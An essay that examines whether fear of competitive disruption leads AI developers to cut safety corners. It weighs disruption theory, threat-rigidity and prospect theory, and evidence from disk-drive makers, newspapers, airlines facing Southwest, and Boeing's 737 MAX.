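# Does fear of being disrupted make AI developers cut safety corners?

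## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build the most capable AI models. Before they release a new model, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Many of them have also published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of this work is voluntary, so a company can choose to do less of it.

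A common claim is that fear of being disrupted makes AI developers want to cut safety corners. On this account, a developer that sees a rival's product may take its customers rushes out its own and skimps on safety. Bengio and colleagues give a cautious version, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful competitor. People who work at the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, according to the full text reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma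 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if neither did.

The signatories did not make the full claim, though. A company can refuse to slow down and still run every test it had planned. One of the 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went further and traced quite severe harm scenarios to corner-cutting and pressure to deploy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a firm's wish to survive probably adds to the distortions of competition and makes it even less careful about rare disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), however, warns that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can encourage caution. On that view, anyone claiming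 that competition reduces safety has to demonstrate it in each setting.

### Disruption, incumbents and challengers

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School introduced the term "disruption" in the 1990s to name one way large firms lose their markets. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What is disruptive innovation*, describe a smaller company with fewer resources that successfully challenges established businesses. The newcomer's product is at first worse by most customers' standards, but it is cheaper, smaller or easier to use, so it wins over people at the bottom of the market or people who had bought nothing of the kind before. The established firm does not much want these low-margin customers, so it leaves them to the newcomer, whose product then improves.

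Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014) gives the example of Toyota, Honda and Nissan, which took a large share of the American car market with small cars that were cheap and reliable but less comfortable and less safe than Detroit's. A Detroit firm that had simply matched those cars would have given up some safety.

Most people use "disruption" far more loosely than Christensen did. Uber is a favourite example, but the World Economic Forum (2016) reported that Christensen did not consider it disruptive. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) found 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016 that used the theory's terms, compared with 133 academic articles in management. They complained that writers apply these terms to any new threat.

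The difference matters because the strict theory predicts nearly the opposite of rushing. An established firm ignores the newcomer, or retreats towards its better customers, and sees the danger late. How often this happens is disputed. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that industry experts judged only 7 of 77 textbook cases to fit the whole theory. Most rivalry between AI developers does not look like this. When one company releases a model that writes better code for customers who already pay for code, Christensen would call it a sustaining innovation, meaning an improvement of a kind that existing customers value. People who say that AI companies fear disruption usually use the word loosely, to mean displacement by any new technology.

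Christensen and colleagues treat disruption as relative to the firm, and this part of the strict theory does apply to AI. The internet helped mail-order retailers, which could keep selling in the same way, and hurt shops, which could not. Similarly, a chatbot that answers questions endangers a company that depends on search advertising much more than a company with no search business. An incumbent is a firm with an established business that a new technology could take away. A challenger is a firm that is trying to take that business and has little of its own at stake in the market. *Foundations for Growth*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that incumbents have more resources and more to lose. The same company can be a challenger at one time and an incumbent at another. OpenAI was the challenger when Google declared a "code red" in 2022, and OpenAI declared its own over a Google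 model in 2025.

Fear depends on what a firm's leaders think they stand to lose to a rival, whether or not they are right, so the relevant quantity is perceived threat. Amabile and Conti (1999) give the standard definition from organisational research, in which a threat is an outside event or circumstance that people perceive as a source of harm to their vital interests. This definition includes a company that panics over a weak rival but excludes one that is calmly losing its market.

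### What counts as cutting a corner

A developer cuts a safety corner when it shortens, skips, overrules, postpones or redefines a safety step so that it can move sooner. The clearest example is a shortened test. Developers often hire a red team, a group of people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and a company in a hurry can give the team days instead of the planned weeks. The results may not reveal the problem, because a rushed test can find fewer weaknesses than a thorough one. Bengio and colleagues note that the number of attack rounds and the tools available affect what a red team finds, and that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low.

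A company can also relax a threshold, the level of danger at which it has promised extra safeguards. For example, it can switch from measuring a model's total risk to measuring its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose. If three rivals already sell models that can help an amateur make a poison, a fourth adds little risk and so stays below the threshold. Executives can also launch a model when the safety staff have asked for more time to review it. The company can publish the system card, which reports the model's tests and limits, weeks after the public has started using the model. It can also rewrite its safety framework before the launch so that the launch complies with it.

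Some such changes don't cut corners. For example, developers have good reason to drop a test once nearly every model scores close to the maximum, because the scores no longer distinguish between models. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before a release, whether a developer was right to accept a given risk. Without an outside standard, the practical comparison is with what the same company did for its previous model or had publicly promised to do.

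### Four links

To show that fear of disruption made a company cut a corner, one has to establish four things:

1. The company's leaders believed that a rival could take something they had.
2. The company moved faster than it otherwise would have.
3. It dropped or weakened a safety step.
4. The threat was the reason, so that without it the company would have kept the step.

AI developers can race faster without cutting safety corners, but much of the argument about AI races doesn't separate the two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable, while the share for safety research stays fixed at 5 percent. Three competing developers take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts.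 Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule. These figures describe an invented scenario and are not forecasts, but the model shows how a race can be far more dangerous even when no developer cuts corners. Knowledge of how to make AI safe builds up month by month, so developers in a faster race have less of it when they reach each dangerous level of ability.

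The reverse also happens. A company can thin out its safety work to save money, with no change to its launch date.

### Other causes that look the same from outside

The fourth link is the hardest to establish, because several other motives lead to the same hurried launch.

The size of the prize could also make developers hurry. In Gan's model, developers feel no fear. They race because arriving earlier improves their odds of winning, and because each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. According to Quartz, an essay by Amodei makes a similar point, that the rewards of AI are so large that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. A company motivated by the prize should hurry even when no rival is close, while a frightened one should hurry most just after a rival's success.

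Investors also push AI companies to move fast. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent, and a company that raised money by promising rapid progress has to show it, whatever its competitors do. If investor pressure causes the haste, one would expect the haste to follow funding rounds and share sales.

Rivalry between states is a separate pressure. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A developer may share that worry or merely find it useful. Either way, the worry concerns a country's position and would remain if the developer had no domestic competitor. A Chinese company's release is harder to classify, because it can make an American firm fear for its business and the US government fear for the country's strategic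 position at the same time.

Companies can rush products even when they have no rivals. Software companies set launch dates, miss them and cut the remaining work. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* named competition as a major factor in chatbots that tell users whatever keeps them talking. Competition may be a factor, but a monopolist would also want to keep its users talking.

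Lastly, a company may believe that the danger is small or still far off. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the leading firms' attitude to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there". A developer that thinks this way would skip the same test even when nobody was threatening it. This suggests that the most useful comparison available is with how the same company treated a similar product when it faced no such threat.

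### Two predictions about threatened organisations

Psychologists and management scholars have two well-known theories about whether fear makes people take risks, and the two seem to disagree.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity hypothesis in 1981. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* explains that when an organisation is threatened, its members take in less information and control moves into fewer hands. Together these effects push the organisation back to whatever it already does best. For example, the owner of a restaurant losing customers to a new place across the street might take the ordering away from the chef, drop the experimental dishes and return to the menu of ten years ago. If members blame the trouble on their own failings or do not expect to win, control should instead loosen and dissent appear. Staw and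 colleagues based their argument on earlier studies and collected no new data, and much of their evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of later work and found the theory popular but loosely applied.

Prospect theory, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, suggests that a company facing a loss may gamble. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report that they commonly seek risk when they must choose between a sure loss and a substantial probability of a larger one. Suppose that a company will certainly lose $100 million of business if it holds a product back for testing. If it skips the tests, there is a 60 percent chance that the product fails and costs it $200 million, and a 40 percent chance that it loses nothing. Skipping the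 tests costs $120 million on average, so testing is the better choice. Suppose also that a loss hurts in proportion to its square root, which is a simple way to make the second $100 million hurt less than the first. The sure loss then hurts by √100 = 10 and the gamble by 0.6 × √200, or about 8.5, so the company skips the tests. If these were gains instead of losses, the same arithmetic would make the company cautious, and it would take a certain $100 million over a 60 percent chance of $200 million.

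This would seem to make incumbents reckless and challengers careful, but challengers may take risks too. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people like a small chance of a very large prize, which is roughly what a challenger has.

*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) tries to reconcile the two theories. It proposes that people take risks when they expect to lose resources, such as money, and fall back on accepted practice when they expect to lose control. Under this proposal, a developer losing subscribers to a rival would take risks, while one facing events it cannot influence would copy what respectable firms do. Real threats often involve both kinds of loss, however. In studies the paper cites, managers' ratings of the two correlated at 0.50 to 0.56.

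For AI developers, the two theories may be less opposed than they look, because the effect of rigidity depends on the company's routine. A company that always runs eight weeks of tests will keep running them if it becomes more rigid. But if its strongest habit is to ship products quickly, rigidity will lead it to keep doing that, and the concentration of control at the top makes it easier to overrule a safety team that objects. Either theory is therefore compatible with both a weakened safety step and an intact one, so neither outcome can show by itself which theory fits a given case.

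### Where the evidence comes from

Company statements are the most plentiful evidence, but they can mislead in both directions. A developer has a strong reason to deny that it rushed. It also has some reason to say that rivals leave it no choice, since that explains the haste without blaming its own staff. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A memo written before a decision is better evidence than an interview given after it. Developers also know far more than they publish, including how their models did on internal tests.

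Leaks and the accounts of departing staff come from closer to the decision. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing and of gambling with people's lives. These people know the work at first hand, but those who leave in protest are already unhappy with the company, and few of them were in the meeting where executives chose the launch date. Court filings can include emails from that meeting, and sometimes testimony under oath, but lawyers choose the passages to win a case that may be about something else.

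Experiments can test causes directly because the researcher controls the conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game. The study's preregistered hypotheses failed. The result in the title came from exploratory analysis afterwards, so it needs further testing before it can be relied on. The players were also individuals with small stakes and no safety department to overrule.

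Statistics on real firms avoid that problem. In an industry with hundreds of factories or airlines, researchers can compare accident records under strong and weak competition, although accidents are a rough measure of care and the records don't show motive. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, little incident reporting, so the statistical evidence has to come from other industries.

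## How threatened incumbents behave: 77 industry cases, disk drives, newspapers and airlines

Christensen's strict theory predicts that incumbents will respond too little to a newcomer rather than become reckless. He and Michael Raynor wrote, in a passage quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review, that "disruption has a paralyzing effect on industry leaders". They blamed budgeting that steers money towards better versions of what a company already sells. A paralysed company would probably keep all its safety procedures, because nobody would see a reason to hurry.

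The claim that fear of disruption makes AI developers cut safety corners depends on incumbents noticing the threat early and moving faster because of it. Economists and management scholars have found some incumbents that do this and some that don't.

### The 77 textbook cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory of disruptive innovation on its own examples in a 2015 article for MIT Sloan Management Review. They took 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* and questioned at least one expert on each. The journal's editors report 79 experts, while King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, reports 82. Of those 82, 58 percent were academics, and the rest were financial analysts, people who had written industry histories and people who had worked in the industries. The interviewers promised anonymity and did not mention disruption until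 the end, so that the experts would have less reason to defend or attack a famous theory.

The survey covered four elements of the theory:

| Element | Cases that had it | Cases that lacked it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 | Local butchers, whose tools and methods had not changed for decades when the big meatpackers arrived |
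| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 60 | Hand-drawn animation, which lost to computers because it cost too much |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 30 | Postal services, whose managers had little control over prices or labour practices when email arrived |
| Incumbents floundered, meaning that they lost substantial market share | 48 | 29 | Business lenders, whose existing work credit scoring supported |

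Only seven of the 77 cases had all four elements of disruption theory, among them Salesforce.com, Amazon and Intuit's QuickBooks. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh sided with the theory, so the count is biased in the theory's favour.

The third row matters most for a claim about fear. The survey covered whether incumbents could have made a simpler, cheaper and still profitable product, and whether legal or contractual barriers had stopped them. It did not cover whether they had tried to respond, or how quickly. The 47 cases are therefore ones in which incumbents could have acted, and we don't know how many did not.

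The interviews are more mixed than either the theory or its critics would suggest. A historian of bookselling said that higher-end bookshops at first underestimated the threat from shops in malls. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef because the meat was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. But an expert on disk drives said that although Seagate overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead, Seagate and its competitors responded effectively most of the time. Christensen himself co-wrote a teaching case about a startup with a camera as thin as a credit card. Its managers hoped that the big camera companies would ignore it, but one of them noticed, brought out a better camera and drove the startup from the market. King later concluded that incumbents "will seldom ignore new entrants".

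One of the experts, who directed a research programme on corporate strategy, said that incumbents able to compete tended to adopt the new technology, while weaker ones took what profit they could from the declining business. If that is typical, a threat makes some companies hurry and others give up, and an average would hide both responses.

Incumbents also lost for reasons that had little to do with how fast they moved. American steelmakers had agreed to expensive pensions and health care while trade barriers protected them, and a quicker response to foreign steel would not have removed those costs. Kodak was not among the 77 cases, but Christensen often used it as an example. According to King, Kodak did sell digital cameras and for a time led the North American market with a 28 percent share. It still went bankrupt, because cameras without film were a small business with thin margins.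 Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals to make other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays, and survived.

### What the theory's defenders replied

In the journal's next round of articles, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objected that the theory has more than four elements, that more than 40 earlier articles had tested or challenged it, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, called the percentage of matching cases "meaningless". He read Christensen as offering only a way to tell which inferior products are likely to take a leader's market, not as trying to explain every reason a successful business declines. Ezra Zuckerman of MIT asked whether the theory's most important ideas might be ones that neither side had emphasised.

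The complaint about the number of experts does not seem very damaging, because a few mistaken answers would not turn seven cases into a majority. A mistake that ran through all the interviews could, and it would matter most on the second element, whether improvements ran ahead of customers' needs. Experts saw this in only 17 cases, so at most 17 could have passed the whole test, whatever the experts said about the other elements. This element is also the hardest to judge. A doctor asked about surgery wondered what going too far would look like: "too little risk of death?"

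The economist Joshua Gans criticised this part of the test in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. Gans called the second element a "side-show" because a company can serve its customers as well as they want and still lose them to a newcomer. Gans would also exclude the 24 cases in which incumbents were not improving, since the theory is about well-managed companies, and then check how many incumbents in the other 53 suffered a blow they did not recover from.

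The published totals don't show how often incumbents floundered in the 53 cases that remain after 24 are discarded. Incumbents floundered in 48 of the original 77 cases. If those 48 include all 24 discarded cases, incumbents floundered in 24 of the remaining 53, or 45 percent. If they include none, incumbents floundered in 48 of the 53, or 91 percent. Either figure would also count companies that lost market share and later recovered, which Gans wanted to exclude.

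King's co-author replied on the same page that, in Christensen's account, the excess improvement lets the newcomer in, and that Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases themselves. That seems a fair defence of the test as a test of what Christensen wrote. But someone who only wants to know how threatened companies behave can side with Gans and ignore the second element. More than a decade later, researchers still disagree about what the theory says. Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on disruptive innovation and still saw a need to propose a new definition.

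### Why disk-drive makers were late

An incumbent that sees the newcomer clearly may still have a financial reason to wait. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured this reason in the hard-disk industry, which Christensen had studied to develop the theory. Disk makers went through several product generations, each with a smaller disk than the last. An earlier version of the paper, Igami (2013), found that only about half of the incumbents ever made the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

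Economists have three explanations for such a gap. The first is cannibalisation, where a company's new product takes sales from its old one. Suppose a new drive would earn any maker $10 million a year. An entrant gains the whole $10 million. An incumbent that already earns $7 million from an older drive, and whose customers would all switch, gains only $3 million, so it has less reason to bear the cost of starting early. The second is pre-emption, which gives an incumbent more reason to start early, because the market has room for a limited number of makers and an incumbent can discourage others by getting there before them. The third is cost, which could favour either side, because incumbents have experience but may have a slow bureaucracy.

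All three forces act at once in the historical record, so Igami built a mathematical model of the industry to separate them. Each year in the model, incumbents decide whether to leave the market, carry on with their 5.25-inch drives or start making 3.5-inch ones, while potential entrants decide whether to enter. Each company takes into account what it expects the others to do. Igami used prices and sales to estimate production costs and how readily buyers would switch between the two kinds of drive, then found the start-up costs that best explained what the companies actually did between 1981 and 1998.

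Igami could then simulate the industry's history with one of the three forces removed. The 2013 version measured the incumbents' delay as the percentage of entrants that had adopted the new drive by a given year minus the percentage of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period. With all three forces present, the gap was 10.32 percentage points.

Igami removed cannibalisation by splitting each incumbent into two independent companies, one that made only old drives and one that could introduce new ones. The gap fell to 5.27 points, so cannibalisation explained about half of the original gap. The version published in 2017 raised that share to at least 57 percent.

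Neither pre-emption nor cost explains any of the incumbents' delay, because both sped them up. When the simulated companies stopped trying to influence how many rivals they would face, the gap between incumbents and entrants grew by 59 percent, to 16.45 points. Incumbents could also start making the new drives for less than half what entrants paid, and when Igami gave both groups the same costs, the gap widened to 51.73 points.

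The companies in this model look ahead and choose what is profitable. Neither blindness nor fear drives them, yet the model still reproduces the main pattern of incumbents moving late. This suggests that much of the "paralysis" Christensen saw was a sensible wish to protect existing profits. The pre-emption result also supports part of the claim about AI developers, because the prospect of a crowded market made incumbents move sooner than they otherwise would have.

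The two forces together can produce a long wait followed by a rush. In the example above, the incumbent waits because it wants to keep its $7 million. Once a rival's drive is going to take that money anyway, the new drive is worth the full $10 million to the incumbent too. Igami's estimates show a similar pattern, although Igami attributes it to pre-emption. Incumbents' yearly chance of adopting the new drive climbed to 37 percent in 1988, just before demand took off, and then dropped to 1 percent, because about a dozen companies were already making it and another would have earned little. An incumbent that holds a technology back for years and then rushes to launch it may therefore have had the same interests throughout.

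In the theoretical model of *Disruptive Timing*, published in *Management Science*, a newcomer can take advantage of this by timing its move to delay the incumbent's response or prevent it altogether.

### Newspapers: new money and old habits

Both studies treat a response as something a company either makes or doesn't make. Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers going online instead distinguished two forms of inertia, the failure of established organisations to change. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* defines the first, resource rigidity, as a failure to change what a company invests in, and the second, routine rigidity, as a failure to change the processes that use those investments.

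In Nieman Reports' *Reporting on Business*, Gilbert described interviews with the managers of the top 100 newspapers' online operations in 2000. Asked whether the internet was a threat or an opportunity, 54 percent called it a powerful or extremely powerful threat. The newspapers had paid for websites, yet about half of them took more than 75 percent of their sites' content straight from the printed paper.

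Gilbert concluded that managers who saw the internet as a threat funded a response to it, whereas those who saw only an opportunity did not. But the same fear made them stick more rigidly to the way they already worked. For example, a publisher afraid of losing its classified advertisements to websites might hire 20 people for an online edition and then have them work to the print deadline and sell the same advertisements. Gilbert's solution was to put the new business in a separate unit. Managers at the parent company could still see enough of a threat to fund the unit, while the people inside it could see an opportunity and try new things.

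This would explain how prospect theory and the threat-rigidity hypothesis could both be right about the same company. Its managers would gamble with spending to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts, while its working habits became more rigid.

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, only partly replicated the finding in book retailing and telecommunications. They came to think that "threat" combines two separate perceptions: whether managers expect a loss or a gain, and how much control they think they have over the outcome. Managers who expected a loss spent more freely only when they felt moderately in control. Contrary to Gilbert, managers who expected a gain could also spend more freely if they thought the change was important and felt strongly in control. Those who expected a loss and felt they had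 little control could withhold investment, which could then harden their routines further. FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records the outcome as mixed.

König and colleagues developed their revised theory from the cases that prompted the revision, so it was bound to fit them and still needs to be tested on others. It is consistent with George and colleagues' proposal that fear of losing resources and fear of losing control have different effects. If the theory holds for AI, the biggest burst of spending should come from a developer that is behind but believes it can catch up, while one that thinks the race is lost should change much less.

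### Is a safety review a habit or a cost?

Gilbert's distinction matters for AI because a safety review is partly an investment and partly a routine. The company spends money on salaries and computing power and accepts weeks of delay. Staff carry out the steps of the review in order, and someone usually has to approve the result.

A threatened developer could raise its safety budget and cut its testing time in the same month, then truthfully announce that it was spending more on safety than ever. If safety review behaves like other spending, a threat might even help it, since a frightened company spends more and some of the money could go to hiring testers. But a company in a race is often shorter of time than of money. If outside experts need six weeks to attack a finished model, a bigger budget may bring in more experts, but it cannot teach them in two weeks what they would learn in six.

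If a review behaves like a routine, a threat should make a company more likely to keep it, but only when the routine is well established. An airline mechanic who inspects an engine before signing it off is doing what mechanics at the company have done for decades. A review that an AI company introduced two years ago, and that its executives have already waived once, is much less of a habit.

Sticking rigidly to a routine is not always good for safety, either. The problem for newspapers that copied their printed pages onto the web was that they had kept their old procedures. A software company could likewise complete every step of its usual product review for a chatbot and still miss dangers its other products never had, such as giving detailed help with making a weapon. The company would not have cut corners, but its customers would have less protection than the completed review suggested.

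Putting a new business in a separate unit is the usual remedy for rigid habits, but it may be riskier for safety than the habits themselves. Gilbert favoured a separate unit, and King reports that Christensen gave similar advice to incumbents facing unfamiliar technology. König and colleagues also found that separation helped, which ESCP attributes to autonomy and freedom that encourage experiments. In Igami's simulation, incumbents introduced the new drive sooner when an independent company was in charge of it. But a separate unit also escapes its parent's reviews unless someone deliberately carries them over. An incumbent that follows the standard advice could therefore lose a safety step without anyone deciding to drop it.

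My best guess is that a threatened company drops reviews that are new, voluntary and easy to waive, and keeps those that are old and built into everyday work. Researchers could check this by following both kinds of review at one company through the same emergency.

### Airlines under threat from Southwest

All newspapers faced the internet at about the same time, so Gilbert had no unthreatened newspapers for comparison. In the airline industry, a rival can threaten some routes and not others. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) uses this difference to measure how airlines react to a competitor that has not arrived yet.

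The competitor was Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier expanding across the United States. On October 5, 2006, for example, Southwest began flying from Washington Dulles. It already flew from Cleveland, so United and Continental, which flew between the two cities, could see that Southwest might soon start flying that route too. Goolsbee and Syverson calculated that once Southwest operated at both ends of a route, it had an 18.5 percent chance of starting to fly that route in any given quarter, around 70 times the chance on other routes. They treated Southwest's arrival at the second airport as the start of the threat and its first direct flight as entry.

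Their data covered 704 threatened routes from 1993 to 2004, and Southwest had entered 533 of them by the end. By the quarter in which the threat began, the incumbents' average fares were already 17 percent lower than two to three years before. After Southwest entered, fares were eventually 29 percent lower than in that earlier period, so more than half of the drop came before Southwest started flying the route.

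The timing suggests that the airlines were reacting to news of Southwest's plans. Fares seem to have started falling about nine months before Southwest opened at the second airport. Southwest typically announced a new airport about six months ahead, but people in the industry could hear about it earlier because the company had to negotiate for gates. The incumbents did not make the same cuts on other routes from the same airports, so a general fall in costs is an unlikely explanation. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, they left fares from nearby O'Hare alone.

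Goolsbee and Syverson considered whether airlines cut fares before Southwest entered a route in order to keep it out. On routes that Southwest was already certain to enter, where deterrence was pointless, incumbents did not appear to cut fares sharply in advance. That is consistent with deterrence, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out cuts as large as those on other routes. The airlines may also have wanted to win passengers' loyalty before Southwest arrived.

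Later work has made the price result less certain. Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2022 and found that incumbents cut fares by only 6 to 8 percent before Southwest entered a route, and only after it was operating at both airports. This smaller effect was no longer statistically significant when Lawford allowed for correlation between an airline's fares on the same route from quarter to quarter. The cuts after Southwest's entry, of 16 to 18 percent, were much more robust.

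Lawford also noticed that Southwest reported each leg of a journey separately from 1993 to 1998, so a researcher using the older data cannot easily tell a one-way ticket from half of a return. Other studies of the industry also disagree. Lawford cites one that found fares were 4 to 6 percent lower in the year before Southwest entered a route, and another that found they were slightly higher.

But Lawford found that incumbents reacted strongly by adding seats, while Goolsbee and Syverson had found only weak evidence of this. Incumbents increased capacity by 10 to 40 percent before Southwest entered, starting as much as six quarters before the threat began. Lawford thinks airlines have moved from cutting prices to adding seats. I'm a little cautious about treating the earliest increases as a response to Southwest, because growing traffic on a route would lead incumbents to add seats and would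 also attract Southwest.

The incumbents probably did react to a threat before it turned into competition, although how and how much they reacted is less clear than it seemed in 2008. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that threatened incumbents are paralyzed, especially since Southwest's rise is one of Christensen's own cases. An expert whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed about it said that structural constraints held the older airlines back. To copy Southwest, they would have needed different aircraft and new workers, airports and gates. They could not make these changes quickly, though they were able to change fares.

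AI developers may well behave in the same way. A company that learns of a rival's model cannot train a better one within a week, but it can bring forward the launch of a model that is nearly ready, and testing is one of the few steps left before that launch. If threatened companies first change whatever is quickest to change, safety tests are at greater risk of being cut than their small share of the budget would suggest.

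The airline studies cannot confirm this, because ticket data contain no information about safety. An airline that lowers its fares by 17 percent could accept a smaller profit or spend less on maintenance and training, and the fares would look the same either way. The other studies also lack safety data. King and Baatartogtokh asked about market share, Igami recorded when companies adopted a new drive, and Gilbert and König looked at investment and working habits. To find out whether threatened companies also take less care, researchers have to look at accidents, injuries and inspections.

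## Safety under competitive threat in other industries: Boeing, factories, protein research and airlines

Investigators look into every airliner crash, so aviation has better records of safety decisions than most industries. The most complete record of an established company facing a competitive threat is about Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of documents and two dozen interviews. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which is very critical of both Boeing and its regulator. It cites emails, contracts and meeting minutes for many of its findings.

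### Boeing and the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing played down the threat at first. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft business, told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on its 737. He expected the company to design a new small airplane for the end of the decade instead.

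That spring, according to the New York Times, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn that American was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft, 130 of them A320neos. It also pledged to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet formally approved. Boeing launched that plane in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

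Airbus was selling a better plane to existing customers, which is not disruption in Christensen's sense. But Boeing was an incumbent with a great deal to lose, and updating the 737, a 1960s design, was the cheaper way to respond. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the existing 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which the chief project engineer called a "design objective". In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required this training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more planes, so between $200 million and nearly $400 million depended on the FAA's decision.

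The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software to correct this, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilot. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly when the plane's angle was normal.

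Boeing had an early warning about MCAS in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond after the system activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.

Between 2012 and 2016 Boeing weakened or skipped several safety steps, the first of them a few months before that simulator test:

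- By July 2012 it had cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to a plane's electronics have broken something that used to work.
- In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup calculation of airspeed, which Boeing had already put on its 787. They objected to the cost and to the risk that it would lead to simulator training.
- In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".
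- In March 2016 the programme's leaders gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

Within hours of that last decision, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions.

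A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

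### What the committee documented and what it inferred

The committee had good evidence that Boeing hurried. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told investigators that one of its mantras was "the value of a day". Boeing's emails, minutes and presentations also record most of the weakened safety steps.

The evidence about fear is more indirect. The account of the telephone call, including the claim that it rattled Boeing's executives, comes from the New York Times. The committee also cites the Times for its statement that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. But Albaugh's reversal between January and August is on the public record, and would be hard to explain without the American Airlines order.

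The link between the competitive threat and the weakened safety steps is mostly inferred. The reasons recorded in the documents for rejecting the airspeed system and playing down MCAS are cost and training. These reasons probably mattered more because Airbus was offering airlines a plane that was cheaper to run, but a company with no competitors would also want to save money. The Southwest contract shows how much Boeing stood to lose if pilots needed simulator training. The committee inferred that this potential loss "helped incentivize" Boeing's leaders to prevent such a requirement.

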